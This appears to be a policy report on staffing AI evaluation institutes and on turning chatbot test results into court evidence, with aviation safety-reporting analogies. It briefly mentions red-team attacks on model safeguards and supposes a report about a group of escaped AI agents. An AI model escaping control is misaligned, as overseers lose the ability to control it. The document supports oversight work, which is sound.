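The Trump administration launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into federal agencies for two years, aiming for 1,000 people in the first group. Only ten had begun work at the start of June 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*. That number rose to about 60 later that month and about 500 by November 17, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office in charge of the program, announced the November figure at a conference,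 and *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) also reports it.

The program found candidates faster than agencies could bring them on. By May it had hired roughly 200 people, but only ten had started work. An Energy Department official blamed lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs a federal program for approving cloud software, wrote in a post that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult, and the government briefly placed him on leave for it. From June to November, agencies added almost 90 people a month. At that pace the program would reach its goal around May 2027, more than a year after it began offering candidates to agencies.

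The Tech Force could supply an audit team with programmers, but probably not with its senior testers. An early-career recruit may write excellent test software but lack the experience to defend a result against a developer's chief scientist. The program's two-year term is also short for litigation.

### Staff who used to work for the companies

People who have worked at an AI company know where the evidence is. A former engineer can say which log records a suppressed alert, or recognize that a "technical limitation" is really a setting. Both national institutes recruited people with this experience from the start. CFG's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* says that the institutes made hiring people from frontier companies a key performance indicator, and that UK AISI gained more than 50 years of frontier-company experience within three months.

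The same people may own shares in their former employer, have friends there or hope to return. US law bars federal employees from working on a matter that affects their finances, or those of a company they are negotiating a job with. A regulation exempts publicly traded shares worth up to $15,000 in a company involved in the case. The exemption doesn't cover unlisted shares or options, and an early employee may hold millions of dollars' worth. Another rule normally keeps new employees off matters involving a former employer for a year, though the agency can waive it.

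CAISI's testers have to disclose their finances within 30 days of starting and every year afterward. The form is confidential, so the agency's ethics officers can check it but a defendant or journalist can't. A host could safely publish a list of the companies each tester is barred from working on.

Such exclusions are manageable if the team's members come from a mix of employers. If one of eight testers came from OpenAI, seven can still test its models, but if four did, only four can, and the people with the most relevant knowledge are all excluded. Excluded staff can still explain in general how a type of system works, as long as they don't choose the tests, score the answers or see the draft findings.

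### Staff who leave for the companies

US federal law permanently bars former government employees from representing a company to the government on a specific matter they worked on, but it generally doesn't stop them from joining a company they tested. EU staff must notify their former institution of any job they take within two years of leaving, and the institution can forbid jobs that conflict with their former work.

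A longer ban would discourage testers from favoring companies they hope to join, but it could make recruiting very hard. A tester who could earn $1 million at a company would lose that much by sitting out a year, more than five times the federal salary of $195,200. The government could keep paying the federal salary during the waiting period. If two of eight testers left each year, this would cost $390,400 a year, less than repeating a year of compromised tests. The ban could also cover only the companies that a tester had tested in their final year.

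Evidence is mixed on whether regulators who later move to industry are more lenient beforehand. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. On the whole, those who later joined law firms defending the SEC's targets had enforced more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found the opposite among US patent examiners, who granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, especially when those firms were hiring.

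AI testers are probably more like the patent examiners than the lawyers. The lawyers joined firms that value a fierce opponent, and seldom the companies they had sued. An AI tester judges one company's product at a time, has wide discretion and may have only half a dozen likely employers. But testers also have a career incentive to be tough, because breaking a famous model's safeguards is excellent publicity for a security researcher. The risk of leniency is therefore greater in decisions that nobody else sees, such as dropping a line of questioning, than in a public contest to find flaws. A host can log those decisions and have a second tester review them.

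### Secondees and money from industry

A secondee works for one organization while still employed by another. This creates a stronger conflict of interest than hiring a former employee, because the secondee will return to the employer, which may still be paying them. Accounts differ on whether the Tech Force uses secondees. FedScoop describes it as recruiting early-career workers, while heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* says it lets nearly 30 AI companies place about 1,000 of their own employees in government. Anyone adding a Tech Force engineer to an audit team should ask who pays that person and whether a company has promised to take them back.

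Industry secondees should not have access to live cases, even those involving other companies' models. An engineer on loan from Google who tests an unreleased OpenAI model learns a competitor's secrets, and OpenAI could reasonably refuse to cooperate. Secondees can instead build general testing software that others will inspect.

Companies can also create dependence without lending staff. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That is three times UK AISI's yearly budget. The resources may be more computing credits than cash, but the laboratory will still depend on its donors.

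### What eight specialists cost and can finish

IFP's method gives a reasonable cost estimate for a federal team. It starts from a salary of $195,200 and multiplies it by 1.8, a ratio based on NIST's accounts, to cover benefits and the agency's internal costs. It then adds 10% for other overheads, plus 10% of the total for contractors and 8% for computing.

| Yearly cost of eight specialists | Amount |
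|---|---|
| Salaries | $1.56 million |
| Benefits and internal costs | $1.25 million |
| Other overheads | $0.28 million |
| Contractors | $0.31 million |
| Computing | $0.25 million |
| Total | $3.65 million |

CAISSI's $10 million would pay for about 22 specialists on these terms. IFP acknowledges that a flat salary understates what senior technical staff cost.

A similar team at UK AISI would have a lower wage bill. One person at the top level, two at the second, three at the third and two at the fourth would together earn about £915,000 if each were paid the middle of their band. Pension contributions bring that to £1.06 million ($1.43 million), before payroll tax, offices and computing.

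Eight people who each work 46 weeks a year supply 368 weeks of work. If they spend a quarter of that time building tests, training and doing paperwork, 276 weeks remain for evaluations and investigations. If a full evaluation takes four specialists six weeks, the team can finish 11 a year, at about $330,000 each. A contested investigation might take two specialists half a year, or 46 weeks of work. The team could finish six of those a year, at about $610,000 each, or six evaluations and two investigations with some time to spare. These workloads are assumptions, and one hostile developer could double the work an investigation takes.

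### Computing and clearance

The computing allowance looks small, at about $22,000 for each of the 11 evaluations. If a test has an AI agent attempt a long task at $50 per attempt, the 299 attempts needed to catch a failure that occurs in 1% of attempts would cost about $15,000. Catching a failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts would take 2,995 attempts and cost about $150,000, more than half the year's allowance. UK AISI has priority access to a public computing program worth over £1.5 billion. A team without comparable access will either run fewer attempts or accept free access from the developer it is testing.

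Classified work also needs separate computers. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) argues that shortages of classified computing delay or end government projects to adopt AI. Testers using classified attack methods on a model would compete for the same equipment.

They also need security clearance, which can exclude a specialist for years. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. But its two middle levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moves to London in 2027 could start unclassified work immediately but might have to wait until 2029 for a counterterrorism check and until 2037 for access to the most secret material. CAISI avoids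 part of this problem by employing only US citizens, but that excludes many researchers already working in the country. A sensible host would require clearance only for the few posts that need it.

### When three people leave

If three of the eight leave and nobody replaces them for a year, the team loses 38% of its staff but more than half of its output. The remaining five people supply 230 weeks of work. Building tests and doing paperwork still take 92 of those weeks, which leaves 138, enough for five evaluations instead of 11. If replacements become fully productive after nine months, the team finishes seven.

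Departures can reduce a team's capacity by more than they reduce its headcount. If eight staff each have a different skill and each case needs two of those skills at random, a team that loses three people can handle only 36% of cases (10 of 28 pairs). A contractor may fill a gap in an unclassified evaluation, but is a poor substitute for an investigator who has spent six months reading a company's records.

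If each specialist has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others, an eight-person team will lose three or more about one year in five. Departures also cluster. A political decision can move several people at once. In October, for example, Reuters reported a plan to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. People hired at the same time on fixed terms of the same length will also reach the end of their terms together. A host should stagger fixed terms, train a second person in each essential skill and require testers to leave scripts that a colleague can run.

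### What AI tools can take over

AI agents can already write much of the test software, run thousands of trials and sort the answers. UK AISI's misuse team builds automated tools for attacking models' safeguards. IFP describes evaluators combing through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning, which software can also speed up.

Suppose an evaluation takes 24 weeks of work, 14 of which go to coding, running tests and reading output, and AI tools cut those 14 weeks to four. The other ten weeks would still go to choosing questions, investigating odd results, dealing with the developer and defending the findings. The same team of eight could then finish 19 evaluations a year instead of 11. Six people could still do 11, but they might lack two of the skills the team needs. Hosts should probably keep all eight and run more tests, because developers also use AI to work faster.

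An AI grader's mistakes matter less if they are random. If a model fails once in a thousand runs and the grader misses one failure in ten, testers can compensate with about 330 more runs. But if the grader always misses a particular kind of failure, more runs won't reveal it, so people still have to read a random sample of the answers it passed. A grader may also share the blind spots of the model it grades, and using a rival company's product invites a conflict-of-interest objection in court. Testers can use graders from at least two companies and examine the disagreements.

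### Which hosts recruit best

UK AISI has the strongest record. It grew to about 250 people, roughly 90 of them technical, in its first two years, while the EU AI Office struggled to fill senior posts. AISI's pay is good for government work in London, and it also offers access to unreleased models, large amounts of computing power, the freedom to publish and colleagues who have worked at the top companies. It can hire foreigners. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that it works like a startup within government. According to Computer Weekly, it is becoming part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which should appeal to people who want to influence decisions.

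Keeping technical staff is harder. The institute's careers page describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Both still praise the institute there, so their departures don't suggest a quarrel, but a host that recruits ambitious researchers should expect them to leave.

CAISI has shown that a small American office can attract excellent people. Transformer describes the office's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington, and the office's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led alignment work at OpenAI. A hiring halt, a small budget and repeated changes of leader now make recruiting harder.

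The EU AI Office can offer staff the chance to enforce a law on frontier models, which neither institute can, but it still lost at least two people to UK AISI in 2025. Its hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) requires EU citizenship, a second EU language and a general recruitment test, and offers an initial contract of one year, renewable up to six. These conditions have little to do with testing models. For technical posts, the Commission could offer a three-year initial contract and drop the second-language requirement, though it might need to change the staff rules.

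State agencies and attorneys general have the least to offer frontier specialists, and the cuts at the FTC make federal enforcement jobs look insecure. But Bloomberg Government reported that states have recruited technologists from large technology companies for privacy work, so some people will accept lower pay for the chance to work on a case against a company. A state could pay one senior engineer well enough to stay for several cases, and borrow biologists and specialists in model internals when a case requires them, instead of recruiting a whole frontier team.

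## Turning test results into evidence and passing them to enforcers

A judge may exclude a sound test result from a jury trial, even if a well-staffed team produced it. Researchers usually study what a model can do rather than what a particular product did to its customers, which is what a court wants to know. For example, if an institute tested an unreleased version with the safeguards off, the result would be of little use to a court deciding whether a company misled its customers, because no customer ever had that version.

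Suppose a US government institute runs 400 test conversations with a public chatbot in March. In each one, a simulated user says she is 14 and asks about something risky, such as fasting for a week or mixing medicines. An AI grader marks 24 of the replies (6%) as dangerous. The company's website promises stronger safeguards for anyone who says they are under 18, and a state attorney general wants to sue for deception. The 6% figure would be good enough for many research papers, but a defense lawyer would ask which version of the chatbot gave those replies, how often the grader is wrong, and whether the institute left out other tests it ran.

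### What a judge checks before admitting an expert

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal courts. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), requires the side calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. The expert's knowledge must help the jury or judge, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, the methods must be reliable, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. A 2023 amendment spelled out this burden because many courts had been letting juries weigh testimony based on insufficient data or misapplied methods.

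To judge reliability, courts often start with the factors listed in *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court case: whether the method can be tested, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it produces errors, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. No single factor is decisive. The official notes in the U.S. Code add others, including whether the expert ruled out obvious alternative explanations and whether the opinion came from research done independently of the lawsuit. An institute that routinely studies chatbots has an advantage on that last factor over an attorney general's technologist who designed a test because the office was considering a lawsuit.

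The rule is not especially hard to satisfy. According to the same notes, judges rarely reject experts, and an expert's method has to be reliable but the conclusion need not be right. The expert must not claim more than the method supports, however. The institute's tester could describe the 24 replies and estimate a failure rate for questions like those in the test. She could not tell the jury that the chatbot gives 6% of American teenagers dangerous advice, because nobody sampled the questions that teenagers actually ask.

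State attorneys general often sue in state courts, which have their own rules of evidence. Many of these courts follow *Daubert*. California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier laws, all use some form of the older test from *Frye*, a 1923 case. It requires a new scientific method to be generally accepted in its field. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, warns that it is hard to say what acceptance means for a specific AI application. A new chatbot test with a carefully measured error rate might satisfy *Daubert* but fail *Frye* because only one team uses it. Enforcers in those three states therefore have a strong reason to use published methods that several institutes have adopted.

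### The grader's error rate

Mistakes by the grader can matter more than the number of conversations. Suppose doctors check its work and find that it misses 10% of dangerous replies and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If p is the true share of dangerous replies, the share it flags will be about:

0.9p + 0.02(1 − p)

Setting this equal to 6% gives a p of about 4.5%, so roughly eight of the 24 flags are false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged 5% of safe replies, the true rate would be only 1.2%, and about 20 of the 24 flags would be false. A company's expert would quickly do this calculation. The institute can avoid most of the argument by having two doctors read every flagged reply and a random sample of the others, without telling them who wants to sue.

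A grader can also be right for the wrong reason. The National Academies describe software that Stanford scientists built to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Outside reviewers found that the software raised its score when an image came from a portable machine, which hospitals tend to use on sicker patients. A chatbot grader might similarly flag any reply containing the word "overdose", including one that tells a child to call poison control.

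Rule 702 applies to an expert's reliance on an AI grader. The federal committee on evidence rules has also considered a new Rule 707 for AI output that a party offers without an expert. In May, the committee's chair explained in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) that the committee had revised the proposal and would study it further. The revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system produced the output. Any version is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving toward shelving the wider project on AI evidence. Whatever the committee decides, an enforcer should plan to call a witness who understands the grader.

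The chatbot's own replies raise a simpler problem. The state has to show that the chatbot produced them, not that the chatbot is reliable. Similarly, a plaintiff in a car crash case doesn't have to show that a faulty brake is reliable.

### Saving a test so that others can repeat it

For each conversation, a tester should save every prompt and reply in full, with the time, the account's stated age, the model version, the settings and any warning the product displayed. If the product doesn't show its exact version, the tester should record whatever name it shows and ask the company for the exact version later. The file should also include the grader's version and scores, and every run the team abandoned.

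A chain of custody is a record of everyone who has held, copied or opened the evidence. For digital files, testers can add a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if anyone alters a single character. They should calculate the hash as soon as a test ends and store it with another organization. Federal evidence rules let a qualified person certify that a copy's hash matches the original, which can spare that person from testifying in court. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since the hash was calculated, but not that the tester recorded the conversation correctly, so a second person should watch at least some of the runs.

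If the company replaces the March version in May, the saved transcripts are still evidence of what the chatbot did in March, and the tester can testify about them. To repeat the test, the state can ask a court to make the company restore the old version, including its system prompt and safety filters. Companies may keep old weights but discard the filters, so as soon as an attorney general's office suspects a violation, it should send the company a letter telling it to preserve the weights, system prompt and filters. A court can penalize a company that loses data it should have kept for a lawsuit.

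Testers can reproduce a chatbot's failure rate but not its exact replies, even if they restore the chatbot perfectly, because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. If the repeat test finds 15 dangerous replies in 400, compared with the original 24, the two results are compatible, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about 14% of the time. If it finds only five, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times, and somebody has to find out what changed.

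If the company has deleted the old version, its logs of real conversations with teenagers are better evidence than a test of the new one. The National Academies advise judges that they may need to examine how reliable an AI system was at the time in dispute.

### Putting testers and investigators on one team

A joint team is the closest link between an evaluator and an enforcer. The two organizations sign a memorandum of understanding, which should name the case and the staff and specify who owns the notes and who pays. An assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act can let a federal tester work for a state. The tester then works with the lawyers from the first demand to the trial.

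This is the fastest way to use a specialist's knowledge, but it puts the specialist on one side of a lawsuit. The company's lawyers will demand the tester's notes and argue that the institute designed its test to help the state. In a criminal case, prosecutors must give the defendant any material evidence that favors the defense, including evidence held by others on the prosecution team. If an earlier institute test had cleared the chatbot, the prosecutors might have to find the results and hand them over.

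Joint teams would also make other developers less willing to cooperate, so an institute that depends on voluntary access can't form many of them without risking that access. They make more sense for a consumer agency whose technologists already work on investigations.

### Referring a result on request

Under a referral agreement, the enforcer sends the institute a specific written question. The institute's lawyers check what it can share under its contract with the developer and the secrecy laws. The institute then sends its test questions, scripts, transcripts and error rates to the enforcer, whose own expert repeats the test on the public product. The enforcer gets the company's records separately, through a civil investigative demand or a lawsuit.

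The agreement should list the kinds of finding it covers and set a deadline for answering requests, since without one a request can still be unanswered when the model is retired. NIST already has a similar legal framework for investigating building failures. The National Construction Safety Team Act (available on govinfo) requires NIST to sign memoranda with federal agencies that may investigate the same failure, and requires its teams to cooperate with state and local authorities. The Act does not cover CAISI's tests of AI models.

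Referral fails most easily when no enforcer asks for the test results, and an attorney general who has never heard of the March test cannot ask for them. The institute could send enforcers a short monthly list of product types and problems, without confidential details, so that they know what to ask about.

The institute can also refuse to help in court. Commerce Department employees need official permission to testify about their work in most cases that don't involve the federal government, and a state court generally cannot force them to testify without it. A state that builds its case around a CAISSI scientist could therefore lose its main witness if the department refuses permission, so it should hire its own expert before it files suit.

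### Blocking some findings from penalties

With a firewall, staff sort findings before they reach an enforcer. They check whether the rule protects each report, remove identifying details if it does, and use the report to warn others about the danger. They pass reports of conduct the rule excludes, such as crimes, to the authorities.

The choice of legal document matters more here than for a joint team or a referral. Two agencies can agree in writing not to share findings, but preventing a court from enforcing someone else's subpoena usually takes a statute. For example, NASA's confidential reporting system for railroads runs under an agreement with the federal rail regulator and further memoranda with the railroads, according to a filing on omb.report. Those documents bind the organizations that signed them, so a similar promise from one institute would not be enough for an AI developer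 worried about 50 state attorneys general.

A firewall can be too narrow to reassure companies or so broad that it hides lawbreaking. Aviation has tried two versions, one for people who report their own mistakes and one for accident investigations.

### What pilots tell NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

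The FAA, the US aviation regulator, decided to pay for the Aviation Safety Reporting System and have NASA run it. It recognized that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the program, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The system opened on April 15, 1976. Anyone in aviation can report to it, and a NASA analyst removes identifying details before the report goes further.

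NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports. It usually gets over 10,000 a month, and ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) put the monthly average at 11,000 for the first half of 2025. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846, about half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. It has issued over 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports, so the system depends on people reporting many small problems to reveal the serious ones.

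These numbers show that people will report to a body that can't punish them. Reporters can also avoid a penalty, so it's unclear how much of the reporting is due to NASA's independence. Still, pilots seem unlikely to send 10,000 reports a month to the agency that can suspend their licenses. NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable.

NASA says the protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and that staff forward those reports to the relevant agencies with the names attached. For other violations, reporters can avoid a penalty only if they broke the rule inadvertently, did not show a lack of competence, had no violation in the previous five years and reported within ten days. Even then, the FAA can record the violation. The law firm Shackelford describes a case, *Administrator v. Simmons*, in which an airman lost the protection because the violation was deliberate.

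The FAA explains the program in *AC 00-46F* (2021), a circular that does not have the force of law. A separate regulation bars the agency from using the reports for enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes.

An AI version would protect individual employees better than it would protect companies. Removing a pilot's name hides one person among hundreds of thousands. But there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a report about a large group of escaped AI agents would identify the company even if an analyst removed every name.

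### Keeping accident reports out of damages suits

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but cannot fine anyone. *49 USC 1154* (1994) bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages arising from that accident. This lets investigators say what probably caused a crash without deciding who pays the victims' families.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (1998) separates the investigators' factual reports, which courts may still admit, from the Board's own report, which includes its view of the probable cause. Lawyers have to keep the two apart. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech.*, a federal court struck a Board report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

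The U.S. Code's *Structural failures* (2024) also bars the use of NIST's reports on building failures in damages suits. Congress could write a similar rule for CAISSI. The center would put transcripts and failure counts in a factual report that courts could see, and its opinion about the cause in a separate, protected report. Both existing bars concern suits for damages, so similar wording would not clearly stop a state from using the opinion in a suit for civil penalties.

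### When a firewall shelters misconduct

The main objection to firewalls is that a company can escape punishment by reporting its own violations. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used an FAA program for voluntary disclosures to report that it had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 planes. An FAA supervisor let the planes keep flying, and the agency later alleged that they made 1,451 more flights before Southwest inspected them. After two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, the agency sought a penalty, and Southwest agreed in 2009 to pay $7.5 million.

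The case shows why protection should end if the reporter doesn't fix the danger. It doesn't show that NASA's system hides misconduct, because the FAA ran that program itself. An AI firewall could protect a developer that misconfigures a test environment, reports the mistake within ten days and repairs it, but not one that deliberately switches off an alarm. Someone outside the testing team also needs to check a sample of the protected reports, because the staff who receive them have a reason to keep companies happy.

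A broad firewall can also jeopardize evidence that an enforcer found independently. If the institute has a protected report about a problem with a company's chatbot and the attorney general later sues over the same problem, the company may argue that the idea for the suit came from a leak of the report. The state could rebut this with a dated record of the complaint or test that started its investigation.

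### Trade secrets, classified results and records requests

Trade secrets can stop a referral before a case reaches court. A federal criminal statute forbids government employees from disclosing companies' trade secrets without legal authorization, so a CAISSI tester can't simply email a state the design of a developer's safety filter. Once a lawsuit begins, a judge can order the company to produce such material and limit who sees it, perhaps to outside lawyers and experts. The National Academies are skeptical of parties who say they can't show even the judge how their AI works.

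Enforcers also have secrets to protect, such as their test questions. In a federal civil case, an expert witness normally has to give the other side a written report with every opinion and the data behind it. For an AI tester, that data would probably include the questions. A judge can bar the company's engineers from seeing them, but the testers should still keep a second, unused set to check whether the company complies with any settlement.

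Federal criminal courts have a procedure for replacing classified evidence with an unclassified summary, but it doesn't apply to a state consumer case. The practical solution is for someone who hasn't seen the classified result to run a new test on the public product. The institute may not be able to suggest what to test if doing so would reveal the classified result.

Journalists and rival companies can ask for test files under public records laws. The federal law exempts confidential business information and law enforcement records whose release could interfere with a case. Once the institute sends a file to a state, the state's copy falls under that state's law, which has different exemptions. A referral agreement should require the institute to mark the confidential pages and the state to warn the institute before releasing any of them. The agreement can't give the developer more secrecy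 than either law allows.

### The chatbot case from test to lawsuit

In the invented case, the institute tested the public chatbot in March and also had early access to its unreleased successor. Without a firewall, its lawyers would probably sort the material like this:

| What the institute holds | Can it go to the attorney general? | What the state still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and scoring rule | Yes, if the institute owns them | Have its own expert check them |
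| Transcripts from the public chatbot | Usually | Repeat the test on the current version |
| Results from the unreleased model | Only if the access agreement or a law allows it | Test the model after release |
| The company's internal safety tests | Usually not | Demand the originals from the company |
| Classified findings | No, unless an official declassifies them | Start again with the public product |

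The state's expert should test the chatbot both by opening accounts with teenage birth dates and by telling it "I'm 14", because the product may treat the two differently. She should also ask the same questions from adult accounts. If adults and teenagers get dangerous replies equally often, that is good evidence that the promised extra safeguards do little. If teenagers get them half as often, the company can say its safeguards work, though imperfectly.

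The time it takes to reach a lawsuit depends on the link between the institute and the state. The estimates below assume that the two signed their agreement in advance and that the company answers the state's demand without challenging it in court.

| Step, in weeks | Joint team | Referral | Firewall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting permission to share | 1 | 6 | None |
| Preparing the state's test | 1 | 2 | 6 |
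| Testing and medical review | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Getting the company's records | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Preparing the complaint | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 24 | 22, once the state suspects a problem |

Negotiating a joint agreement from scratch could add three months and make that route the slowest. An office in a hurry can also sue before it has all the records, as California did with OpenAI. A trial would still be a year or more away in most courts.

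With a complete firewall, the state works almost as fast as with the other links, but it has to discover the problem without the institute's help. If the first parent complains in September, the state has lost six months and the March version is probably gone. A firewall modeled on the NTSB's would avoid much of this delay by letting the transcripts through and blocking only the institute's opinion of who was at fault.

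The institute also has to warn the company quickly, since children are using the chatbot while lawyers negotiate. The promise made in March would still have been false after a quick fix, but the fix could erase the version of the chatbot that proves it. The institute should therefore save and hash its transcripts before it calls the company. If its rules allow, it should also tell the attorney general the same day, so that the state can send its preservation letter before the engineers start work.
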